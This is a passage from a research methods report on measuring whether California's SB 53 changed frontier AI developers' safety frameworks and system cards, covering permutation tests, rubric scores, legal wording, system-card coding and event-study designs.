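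A permutation test shows that the rise is weak evidence of a change. The average rate per revision was 62.6% before the law and 67.8% after it, a gap of 5.1 points. There are 56 ways to label three of the eight revisions "early" and the other five "late". A grouping produces a gap of at least 5.1 points whenever its three "early" rates total 187.8 or less, which is the sum of the actual early rates (55.7 + 57.1 + 75.0).

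Sixteen groupings meet that condition. Twelve contain DeepMind's low rate of 48%, and the other four combine Anthropic's 56% and OpenAI's 57% with a third rate of 75% or less. The p-value is 16/56, or 0.29. Counting equally large falls as well raises it to 34/56, or 0.61. A gap this large is therefore ordinary for eight revisions that vary this much.

The test would also probably not have detected a sizeable improvement, such as a 10-point drop in silent changes due to SB 53. With these eight rates, the average would have had to fall by about 16 points to give a p-value below 0.05.

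The two periods mostly contain different companies. Only Anthropic and DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Without Anthropic's two revisions, the overall rate hardly changes, from 65% before the law to 67% after.

Excluding the redlined revisions affects the result even more, because four of Anthropic's five came after 1 January 2026. Including all five, each with a silent rate of zero, is defensible and would reverse the result, since the average rate would then fall from 47% before the law to 38% after it.

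SB 53's duty also probably did not apply to all five later revisions in the table. Zhu traced Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as voluntary, and the company uses another document to comply with SB 53. California's law may not cover Naver, a South Korean company. Similar rules also existed in the earlier period, since the EU Code, which calls for a change log from signatories, came out before DeepMind's version 3.0.

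The fall in weakening is no easier to interpret. A law that penalises broken promises gives companies a reason to weaken their promises, so a rise would have been more worrying. Excluding Anthropic, the share of weakenings drops from about 76% to 60%, but the later figure comes from one revision by each of five companies, whose individual shares range from 38% to 73%.

### Scoring frameworks against a rubric

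A researcher can score each version against a fixed list of criteria instead of tracing individual changes. Stelling and colleagues produced the scores mentioned earlier this way, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework one of seven scores between 0% and 100% on each criterion, scoring firm commitments higher than phrases like "we may consider", and then calculated a weighted average.

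Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with 24%, though SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped it write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

Scores suit the comparisons between developers described earlier because they put every framework on one scale. A list of changes doesn't show which framework is more demanding, since a detailed framework with ten weakened commitments may still be far more demanding than a vague one that never changed.

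A framework's total score can stay the same while its commitments change. Suppose a developer drops most of its promise of outside testing, and its score for that criterion falls from 50% to 25%. It also describes its governance more fully, and its governance score rises from 25% to 50%. If the two criteria have equal weight, the total doesn't change. Tracing individual commitments would show one weakening and one strengthening.

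Stelling and colleagues also score whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company that set a numeric safety threshold and later made it four times looser could keep its full score. The scores don't measure whether a company keeps its commitments, either. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

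Two developers revised their frameworks while the scoring was under way, and some of their scores fell. In February 2025 xAI had committed to external red-team testing of its safeguards, but in its August version it said only that it might give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. In version 3.0, from September 2025, DeepMind no longer specified what its monitoring of released models would draw on. Both developers loosened these commitments before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so similar changes in 2026 could not be attributed to the law without other evidence.

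The choice of rubric affects even how companies rank. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of DeepMind, whereas another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it looked at much more than the frameworks. For a before-and-after study, the choice of rubric matters less than applying the same one to every version of a framework, with the company's name and the date removed before scoring.

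### Tracing a law through its wording

A framework's vocabulary can suggest which law its writers had in mind. SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk", while the EU AI Act and the EU Code use "systemic risk". European rules also use "post-market monitoring" and "making available on the market", phrases an American company would be unlikely to choose for itself.

xAI's last two frameworks show how quickly the vocabulary can change. In December 2025 xAI (2025) stated that its framework complied with SB 53 and copied out the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The next version, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June. It refers to systemic risk throughout, cites the EU Code for its terms and mentions neither California nor catastrophic risk.

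In the June version, xAI also dropped the two numeric conditions that its December framework had set for deploying a model. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI now applies general acceptance criteria with "a margin of security". The company removed the names of the benchmarks it used and of the outside organisations, including SecureBio and RAND, that had helped it identify the critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon.

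Other commitments became stronger. xAI now promises a full assessment of systemic risk at least once a year, lists harmful manipulation as a risk, and says its security must also address state-sponsored attackers. In all, Zhu counted 24 weakened, removed or relocated commitments, 10 strengthened ones and 10 new ones. SB 53 requires developers to justify material modifications, but Zhu found no explanation of this revision.

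European law may not have caused xAI to drop its thresholds, even though the timing and vocabulary fit. The EU Code doesn't require a company to abandon a numeric limit, and SB 53 gave xAI a different reason to do so. A regulator can check whether a model answered more than 1 in 20 restricted questions, but it would struggle to prove that a company had misapplied a "margin of security". The new text also doesn't show whether xAI stopped using the old limits internally.

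Some of the wording may not have come directly from any law. A month before xAI's revision, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* stated that its view of residual risk "takes account of the scale and probability of harm". The same sentence appears in xAI's June text, along with a nearly identical passage on internal governance. Both companies also write that they "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but only OpenAI's document sets out such tiers. This suggests that xAI adapted OpenAI's text or that both worked from a common source.

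A common source is plausible because templates exist. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is free for any developer to copy and includes a key showing which passages derive from the EU Code, SB 53 or neither. The key helps researchers trace phrases, but a developer could also pick up EU Code wording from the template rather than from the Code itself.

Simple word counts can also mislead. OpenAI says it uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. A researcher who counted the word would attribute every commitment that OpenAI wrote to satisfy both laws to the EU's law alone.

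Specific duties are easier to trace to a particular law than general vocabulary is. OpenAI promises to record changes and justifications in a change log and publish them within 30 days. The deadline matches SB 53's, while the change log suggests the influence of the EU Code, which gives signatories only five business days to send an update to the AI Office. Zhu found a similar promise in Anthropic's compliance document.

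Before attributing a phrase to a law, a researcher should search for it in frameworks written before the law and in those of companies that the law does not cover. Even if the phrase appears in neither, this shows only that the law influenced the document, not that it changed the developer's safety methods.

### When the law applies to another document

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two safety documents, and a study that tracks only the better-known one can miss most of a company's response to a law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy to describe what it considers best practice, even where that differs from what the law requires. OpenAI makes much the same division between its Frontier Governance Framework and its Preparedness Framework.

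A developer's safety policy and its compliance framework can cover different risks. According to Anthropic, the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Under its compliance framework, Anthropic also assesses cyber offence, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. A researcher who read only the policy might report that Anthropic had made no commitment on cyberattacks, one of the dangers listed in SB 53.

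Tracking one document can lead a researcher to miss a law's effect or to see one that isn't there. Zhu's collection contains no new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework after April 2025, apart from a corrected copy with no material changes. That evidence alone would suggest that SB 53 had no effect on OpenAI's commitments. But if a researcher treated the new governance framework as the successor to the old document, its category for loss of control would look like a response to the law, although the Preparedness Framework already covered several related risks under other names. Stelling and colleagues also had to choose which Anthropic document to score, and they chose the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. That was reasonable for comparing companies' ambitions, but it would be wrong for measuring the effect of SB 53.

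A promise that moves between documents is hard to classify. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to describe plans for independent checks of its risk assessments, sample-based audits of its security controls and tests by expert red-teamers. Anthropic dropped these plans from version 3.0. The nearest equivalent Zhu found was a shorter statement in the compliance framework that the company regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Zhu counts relocations together with weakenings. The new wording is less specific, but if SB 53 obliges Anthropic to follow the compliance framework, California can penalise the company for breaking the vaguer promise and perhaps could not have done so for the detailed one. Only eight changes in the study were relocations, and leaving them out doesn't alter the 75% figure, but they will matter more as other companies separate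 legal commitments from voluntary ones.

A better unit of comparison is everything the company has publicly committed to on a given date. The researcher would combine the documents, label each commitment with its source and legal status, and count a commitment as removed only if it no longer appeared in any of them. The researcher would code changes in wording separately from changes in legal force.

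Outsiders can no longer assemble the full record for Anthropic. The compliance framework's change log lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and the March revision changed the risk tiers in all four risk categories. When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic's portal held only the latest version, so the text in force when SB 53 took effect was no longer available there.

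## Comparing system cards across model releases

System cards report what a developer did with one model, and there are far more of them than framework versions. OpenAI has fully revised its Preparedness Framework only once, but *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers the reports that developers published with 186 models up to September 2025, including 17 from OpenAI.

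Developers publish enough system cards that a researcher can follow a developer's reported testing from month to month and look for a sudden change when SB 53 took effect. The reported testing may not match the actual testing, however. Each card also describes a different model, so two cards can differ only because one model is more dangerous.

### One row per release

The dataset has one row for each model release. The first columns give the developer, the release date, the developer's legal duties on that date and a measure of the model's capability. The other columns contain coders' answers to a checklist, based on the release's system card.

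| Item | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Tests run | The name, subject and version of each test |
| Elicitation effort | The prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget used to draw out the model's full ability |
| Outside testers | Who they were, which version they had and for how long |
| Safeguards tested | Who attacked the safeguards, for how long and which attacks worked |
| Results given | Scores, margins of error and a human score for comparison |
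| Reasons for release | Who decided, which results would have stopped the release and whether staff disagreed |

Reuel and Ghosh's team scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven social topics, such as bias and environmental cost. A 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result. They left out catastrophic risk, but the same scale would suit it. For chemical and biological tests, coders could borrow from the 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025). One criterion covers how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

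Recording only a yes or no for each test would leave out too much detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test in the card for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI used an easier version of the test, in which a model picks one correct answer, and reported the same score of 59% for o3 and its predecessor, o1. Those scores suggest no progress, but on the harder version, which asks for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

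Coders also need to read the documents that a card links to. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven companies by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, notes that Anthropic described Claude Opus 4's safeguards in a separate 25-page report. If Anthropic moved such material into the card in 2026, a coder who read only cards would mistakenly record new testing.

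The elicitation column will probably stay nearly empty. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 published test results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model and test measure lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied essentially none. Developers' reporting of these settings could hardly get worse, so any effect of a law would have to appear as an improvement.

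### Minor releases and later edits

The researcher has to decide what counts as a release. Suppose a developer publishes a card with 20 tests for a major model, then releases four small updates, each with an addendum reporting five tests. The average is 20 tests per release if the researcher counts only the major model, but 8 if the researcher counts all five releases. If small updates became more common in 2026, counting every release would show a decline in the average even if the developer had dropped no tests.

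SB 53's trigger, a new or "substantially modified" model, is a poor rule for deciding which models get a row in the dataset, because developers had no reason to apply it in 2025. A better dataset would have a row for each model with a new name or version number, and would record whether the model's card reports new tests or relies on an earlier model's. The researcher can then run the analysis with and without the minor releases.

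Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, studied nine companies that sell access to their models. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases over 19 months. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic identified the exact version it had evaluated, and it did so only partly, because some of the dangerous-capability results in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 are the highest scores from several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one the company had tested. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) also reports that developers rarely revise their documentation, even after major updates. A row in the dataset therefore describes a model at release and may not describe the one customers are using six months later.

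Developers also edit cards after publication. If a company later added a section to its 2025 cards because of SB 53, a researcher who downloaded its 2025 and 2026 cards in late 2026 would find no difference between the two years. The main analysis should use each card as it stood on the release date and list later edits by date in a separate table.

### The interrupted time-series model

An interrupted time series estimates a law's effect by projecting the earlier trend forward and comparing it with what happened. For the number of tests that developer i reports with release r, the equation is:

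y_ir = α_i + β₁t_r + β₂L_r + β₃(t_r × L_r) + ε_ir

Here t_r is the release date in months from 1 January 2026, so it is negative for earlier releases. L_r is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The other terms are:

- α_i is the level, the number of tests developer i would report on 1 January 2026 without the law.
- β₁ is the trend, the number of tests developers were adding each month before the law.
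- β₂ is the jump at the legal date.
- β₃ is the change of trend, the extra tests added per month once the law is in force.
- ε_ir is whatever else makes one card differ from another.

Suppose a developer's level is 14 tests, the trend is 0.5 a month, the jump is 2 and the change of trend is 0.25. For a model released on 1 July 2026, when t is 6, the equation predicts 14 + 3 = 17 tests without the law and 17 + 2 + 1.5 = 20.5 with it. The estimated effect is 3.5 tests, of which 2 came at once and 1.5 built up over six months.

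Each developer needs its own baseline because developers' shares of the releases change from year to year. If one developer always reports 20 tests per model and another always reports 5, the average is 8 in a year when the first releases two models and the second releases eight. If those release counts are reversed the next year, the average rises to 17, although neither developer has changed its practice.

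Developers seem to have strong reporting habits. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched for safety keywords in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Keyword use varied by developer, and was common in Meta's and Google's cards but rare in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. Most of these models are probably too small to fall under SB 53, and mentioning a risk is not the same as testing for it, but the finding is a good reason to compare each developer mainly with itself.

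The projection assumes that the old trend would have continued in a straight line and that all developers shared it. A rising straight line can't continue for long if the outcome is the share of cards reporting a test, which can't exceed 100%. The jump measures the law's immediate effect only if nothing else changed at the same time and developers waited until the legal date to change their reporting. If they started reporting more in autumn 2025, the equation would include part of the law's effect in the earlier trend and project it forward, making the effect look smaller. The usual margins of error would probably also be too narrow, because one developer's releases are not independent of each other.

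A placebo test can show how easily jumps appear. In Reuel and Ghosh's data, the average score for social-impact reporting rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, too early for Governor Newsom's signing of SB 53 to have had much influence. The EU's duties began in August and may have contributed. But the average was already 0.69 in early 2024, and the two 2025 quarters included only 22 and 11 models, from a changing mix of developers. A researcher should repeat the analysis at many earlier dates and trust the jump in January 2026 only if it is unusually large compared with the jumps at those dates.

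### More capable models trigger more tests

The main rival explanation for fuller system cards is that the models became more capable. Developers' frameworks required more tests and safeguards for more capable models well before SB 53. In May 2025, for example, four months before SB 53 became law, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 could potentially help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's own policy therefore required stronger safeguards, which the 25-page report describes.

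In a hypothetical example, a researcher records whether the system card for each of 60 model releases reports an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

| Cards reporting an uplift trial | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable models | 5 of 25 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| More capable models | 4 of 5 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
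| All models | 9 of 30 (30%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |

Trial reporting doubles overall, from 30% to 60%, but doesn't change within either group. The overall rate rises only because developers release 20 of the more capable models instead of five. If capability grew steadily, the trend in the time-series model would account for some of this increase, but a sudden jump in capability soon after the legal date would look like an effect of the law.

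Such a leap may have occurred with Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic released in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

The researcher can add capability as a term in the equation, preferably using scores from outside organisations. The developer's own risk rating is less suitable because the law might affect how the developer rates its models. A company that faces penalties for breaking its framework has a reason to rate a model just below the level that triggers more duties.

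Grouping models by capability or adding a capability term doesn't work if every model released after the law is more capable than every earlier one. Smaller models may help, because a small model from 2026 can be as capable as a flagship from 2025. If the small model's card reports more tests than the old flagship's, capability can't easily explain the difference. The comparison is still imperfect, because developers often test a small model lightly when they have just tested a larger one.

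Higher capability can also reduce the number of tests. Reed and colleagues explain that a score below human experts' can help rule out a risk. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemical and biological tests with experts' scores. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. Once models pass a test this easily, a developer may reasonably drop it, which a simple count would record as less testing.

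### New tests and reporting standards

The number of tests reported in system cards can rise simply because more tests exist. Suppose four suitable tests exist in 2025 and the average card reports three of them. By 2026 there are eight, and the average card reports six. The count has doubled, but developers are still reporting 75% of the available tests. Recording when each test became available lets the researcher calculate this share for every release. Counting only tests from a fixed 2024 list would also avoid the problem, but many of those tests would be too easy for models in 2026.

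System cards can change for reasons unrelated to disclosure laws. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published a virology test in 2025, and Reed and colleagues found versions of it in the o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cards. The test began appearing in cards that spring, which was unrelated to a California law signed in September.

New reporting standards cause a similar difficulty. STREAM came out in August 2025, after consultation with people at frontier AI companies and a month before SB 53 became law. If system cards in 2026 meet more of its criteria, developers may have adopted it because it was a useful checklist rather than because of the law.

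Sections on topics that SB 53 doesn't cover, such as bias tests and energy figures, offer a partial check. If they grew as much as those on catastrophic risk, developers were probably writing fuller cards for some reason other than the law. But Reuel and Ghosh's team found that reporting on bias and environmental costs had been declining, and one company employee told them that bias was "not a priority right now" and mentioned the political climate. A widening gap between the two kinds of topic could therefore come from that decline rather than from the law.

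### Existing measurements

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023, scores developers on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) assessed 13 developers on one flagship model each. The average score was 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall in scores is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues substantially rewrote the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The way the researchers collect information also affects the scores. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the seven companies that submitted their own reports scored considerably higher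 than the six whose reports the index team wrote.

The average had risen from 37 to 58 the year before, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of that rise to a new procedure that let companies submit information they had never published. The index has moved by about 20 points twice, each time alongside a change in method. A disclosure law would have appeared to raise scores if introduced in the first of those years and to lower them if introduced in the second.

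The 2025 edition can serve only as a baseline for SB 53, since it covered models such as Claude 4, o3 and Grok 3, all released before the law took effect. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that transparency declined in 2025, but this appears to repeat the 2025 edition's result. Many of that edition's 100 indicators cover topics such as training data and energy use. A study of SB 53 would do better to rescore only the few indicators on risk thresholds, outside evaluation and safeguards, using the same wording in both years.

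Reed and colleagues' baseline is closer to the law's subject. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests in the three cards, discussed their disagreements with a third and invited the companies to object. The best-reported test in the o3 card met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly. The best in the Claude Opus 4 card met 11 of 23, and no test in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card met more than five. All three cards failed to meet seven of the criteria. None included an example question, for instance, or a description of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk.

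All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, so they had an interest in its success, but their detailed criteria would let others repeat the work. The seven unmet criteria would be a good place to look for change in the same companies' 2026 cards. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments and results, but not to provide sample questions. An improvement only in the summaries would therefore be more consistent with an effect of the law than an improvement across all the criteria.

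Nobody appears to have published a comparison of individual system cards from before and after 1 January 2026. The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest. Its summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, and it kept 35 indicators from winter 2025 and added two. Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, OpenAI's fell from C+ to C, and xAI's fell from D to F. Seven experts set the grades and chose their own weights, so a lower grade may mean that a company did less or that the experts had come to expect more. The grades also cover many topics besides testing, including military use and whistleblowing.

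The institute's evidence may be more useful than its grades. Its July 2025 sheets list the dangerous-capability tests reported in the system card for each company's flagship model, and the 2026 edition includes the same indicator. Researchers could code both editions with one checklist to compare disclosures from before and after the law took effect, although two data points can't establish a trend.

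### Whether longer cards mean more testing

Cards have become longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) reports six pages of assessments in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. But the Future of Life Institute counted 122 pages in the May 2025 card for Claude 4, so much of the growth came before SB 53.

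These three cards also show how much the estimated effect of SB 53 depends on the projected trend. The cards were released 11 months apart. If length had grown by another 116 pages, the third card would have had 238 pages, close to its actual length. If length had instead grown about twentyfold again, the third card would have had nearly 2,500 pages, and SB 53 would seem to have cut Anthropic's reporting by more than 90%.

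Length is a poor measure of testing even among cards from the same few months. The institute's counts for spring 2025 were:

| Card | Total pages | Pages on frontier risks | Pages on outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 122 | 36 | 2 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | None listed |

Anthropic's card was almost four times as long as OpenAI's but had fewer pages on outside evaluations. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's outside testers did less, since two pages can summarise months of work.

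A long card may also be difficult to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because they depend on Anthropic's internal tools and large computing budgets. Simula considers this common across the industry. A single line giving human experts' scores would have made the Gemini 2.5 Pro results much easier to interpret. Page counts are easy to collect, but they are mainly useful for estimating how long the coding will take.

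### Redactions and missing cards

SB 53 generally requires developers to describe their redactions, but before the law a developer could leave out a test without saying so. Suppose that of ten developers' system cards from 2026, five report a certain test, two contain a redaction that might conceal it, and three neither mention it nor contain such a redaction. If those last three developers followed the rules, between 50% and 70% of the ten ran the test. If four of ten cards from 2025 report the test and six don't mention it, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. The researcher should therefore code "redacted" separately from "not mentioned", and should not assume that a missing mention meant the same thing in both years.

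Missing cards can make a law that improves disclosure look harmful. Suppose three of four developers publish cards with 20 tests each in 2025, and the fourth publishes nothing. A law then compels the fourth to publish a card, which lists four tests. The average among published cards falls from 20 to 16. If the researcher counts the missing card as zero tests, the average rises from 15 to 16. Counting it as zero is reasonable in a study of reporting, but in a study of practice the researcher would be wrongly assuming that the fourth developer had run no tests.

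The Future of Life Institute found no system card for xAI's Grok 3 in 2025. Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies with unusually detailed cards, so their baseline is probably above the industry average. A researcher should list releases from company announcements and other public records before looking for any cards, and keep a row for every model without one.

A complete list of releases still excludes models that developers withhold. If a company withheld a dangerous model because of its test results, it would not have to publish a card, and the dataset would omit a case in which testing had changed a decision.

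## When changes happened relative to the legal dates

The time-series model for system cards tests for a jump at one date, which the researcher picks in advance, so the researcher can mistake an early response for part of the old trend. An event study avoids this by estimating the outcome separately for each period before and after a law, which shows when the outcome changed.

### How an event study works

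In this invented example, a researcher counts the safety practices of covered and uncovered developers every half-year.

| Period | Covered average | Uncovered average | Gap | Gap relative to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 10 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| July–December 2024 | 11 | 5 | 6 | −2 |
| January–June 2025 | 12 | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| July–December 2025 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| January–June 2026 | 17 | 8 | 9 | +1 |
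| July–December 2026 | 18 | 9 | 9 | +1 |

The last column contains the event-study estimates, the β values in this equation:

y_it = α_i + λ_t + Σ_k β_k(C_i × P_kt) + ε_it

y_it is the number of practices developer i follows in period t, α_i is that developer's usual level, and λ_t captures whatever affected all developers in that period. C_i is 1 for covered developers and 0 for the rest, P_kt is 1 when t = k and 0 otherwise, and ε_it is random variation. The sum leaves out a baseline period, usually the last one before the law, so each β is the gap in one period minus the gap in the baseline.

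The gap was stable for 18 months, then rose by two practices in late 2025 and by one more in early 2026. Most of the change came before SB 53 took effect. A researcher who compared only late 2025 with early 2026 would have found an effect of one practice.

### The candidate dates for SB 53

Developers could have responded to any of at least five dates so far, and a first enforcement action under SB 53 would add another.

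| Date | Event | What a response would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill | Developers expected some law eventually, or hoped to show that none was needed |
| 9 July 2025 | Senator Scott Wiener adds the transparency duties to SB 53 | They prepared for specific duties that might never become law |
| September 2025 | The legislature passes the bill | They thought the governor would probably sign |
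| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs it | They acted once the law was certain |
| 1 January 2026 | The duties and penalties begin | They waited until they had to comply |
| None by early December 2026 | First enforcement action under SB 53 | They had doubted that the state would use its powers |

The July date matters more than the bill's introduction in January 2025. According to Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the July amendments added a transparency requirement to the bill's existing provisions on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. A developer that rewrote its safety framework in April 2025 could hardly have been responding to SB 53's framework requirement, but it might have been responding to the general prospect of regulation, since a working group that Newsom convened after the veto had published a draft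 report in March.

Developers' expectations that SB 53 would take effect probably rose in steps. *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation* (Malani and Reif, 2015) models people's behaviour as depending on both the current law and the laws they expect later. Suppose a developer would add five practices if it were certain that SB 53 would take effect, and adds them in proportion to the probability it assigns to that outcome. If it puts the probability at 40% after the July amendments, 80% after the legislature's vote and 100% after the signature, it adds two practices in July, two after the vote and one after the signature. It adds none when the law takes effect on 1 January, although the law caused all five additions.

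By the same reasoning, a law that people expect to end has a smaller effect in Malani and Reif's model than a permanent one, even while both are in force. Developers that expected Congress to override SB 53 would have had less reason to make lasting changes, so an accurate estimate of its effect in 2026 could still understate the effect of a law they expected to last.

### How anticipation biases the estimate

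Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, defines the anticipation effect in a period before the law as:

φ_t = E[Y_t(1) − Y_t(0) | X = 1]

Y_t(1) is what a developer does in period t if the law is going to take effect, Y_t(0) is what it would do if the law were never going to, and X = 1 restricts the average to covered developers. The true effect in the first period under the law is then:

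true effect = θ + φ₀ − δ

θ is the difference-in-differences estimate, φ₀ is the anticipation effect in the last period before the law, and δ is how much faster covered developers would have improved than uncovered ones without the law.

In the example, suppose the gap would have stayed at 6 without SB 53. In that case, covered developers had two extra practices in late 2025 because they expected the law, and three in early 2026. The estimate centred on 1 January is 1, φ₀ is 2 and δ is 0, so the true effect is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3. The simple comparison underestimates the effect by two-thirds because the baseline already includes two of the three extra practices.

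Anticipation can also make an estimate too high. Malani and Reif cite a study of landowners who killed endangered species on their land before a law could restrict development there. A developer might similarly postpone a new safety test in late 2025 to present it in its first mandatory report. If covered developers postponed an average of one practice each, φ₀ would be −1 and the estimate would be one practice too high.

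Taken literally, the definition seems to let a future law affect the past. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that people respond to the decision to adopt a policy, which comes before their response. The paper therefore treats the decision and its implementation as separate causes. For SB 53, researchers could ask what the decision to adopt the law changed, or what its entry into force added once Newsom had signed it. A comparison centred on 1 January may answer the second question correctly, but a legislature considering a similar law needs the answer to the first.

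### Interpreting a change before the law

The early rise in the example might have a cause other than anticipation, such as more dangerous models leading covered developers to improve faster from late 2025. If that faster improvement continued at two practices per half-year, δ would be 2 and φ₀ would be 0, and the law's true effect would be 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. The same averages are therefore consistent with either a law that added three practices or a law that removed one.

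Malani and Reif faced this problem when they studied American states that capped punitive damages, which reduced doctors' legal risk. The supply of doctors in those states began rising before the caps. Researchers usually take such a pattern as a sign that something else was driving both the outcome and the law, but doctors could also have been responding early, because newspapers had discussed the reforms years in advance. When Malani and Reif ignored anticipation, they estimated that the supply of doctors rose by 1.1% after the caps. When they treated the earlier rise as anticipation, they estimated a rise of 1.5% to 2.6% after the caps, plus 0.9% to 1.9% in each of the two years before. They offer no test that cleanly separates the two explanations.

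The lack of an early rise would not rule out anticipation either. If uncovered developers had also expected the law to cover them, both groups would have prepared and the gap would have stayed the same. Fenaroli's method assumes this did not happen, which is a strong assumption for companies close to SB 53's cutoffs.

A test for an earlier difference in trends can miss one large enough to seriously bias the result. In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals and ran simulations based on the 12 that met the study's data requirements. In the worst case, the usual test detected a steady difference in trends only half the time, even though that difference produced a bias larger than the original paper's estimated effect. The 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

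Passing the test can make the bias worse. Suppose the gap between two groups is really rising from 4 to 6 to 8 and the law has no effect, but by chance the researcher measures the middle value as 5. That error makes the rise before the law look like only 1, which may be small enough to pass the test. It also makes the rise after the law look like 3 instead of 2, so the law's apparent effect is larger. Roth's calculations cover steady trends in published papers, but a test with only nine developers would probably miss even more trends.

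### Three remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to move the baseline to a period before anyone expected the law. Using early 2025 as the baseline in the example gives (17 − 12) − (8 − 6) = 3, the correct answer if the gap would otherwise have stayed at 6, but the two groups must then have parallel trends for a full year instead of six months. For SB 53, with a baseline in early 2025, the comparison would also include the start of the EU's duties. A baseline before the SB 1047 veto would avoid more anticipation, but seven of the 12 developers in Zhu's study had not published a framework by then.

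A researcher can also leave out July to December 2025, when developers may have been preparing. Comparing 2026 with earlier periods then again gives 3. But this discards scarce data. Of the eight framework revisions that Zhu used to compare unannounced changes before and after the law, only three came before 2026, and one of those, Google DeepMind's version 3.0, dates from September 2025. Without it there are 21 ways to choose two early revisions from seven, so the smallest possible p-value rises from 1/56 to 1/21, or about 0.048. Dropping these months would also leave out practices that developers might have adopted in advance, such as OpenAI's monitoring of internally used models, which began around September 2025.

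The third remedy is to report a range, using a method from *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) that Roth and colleagues also describe. The method assumes that later differences in trend were at most M times the largest earlier one. In the example, the largest earlier change in the gap was 2, so setting M to 1 gives a range of 1 ± 2, or −1 to 3. The method also assumes that there was no anticipation.

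Fenaroli extends it to allow for anticipation. With a single change before the law, each possible amount of anticipation, a, gives a range of:

θ + a ± M × |Δ − a|

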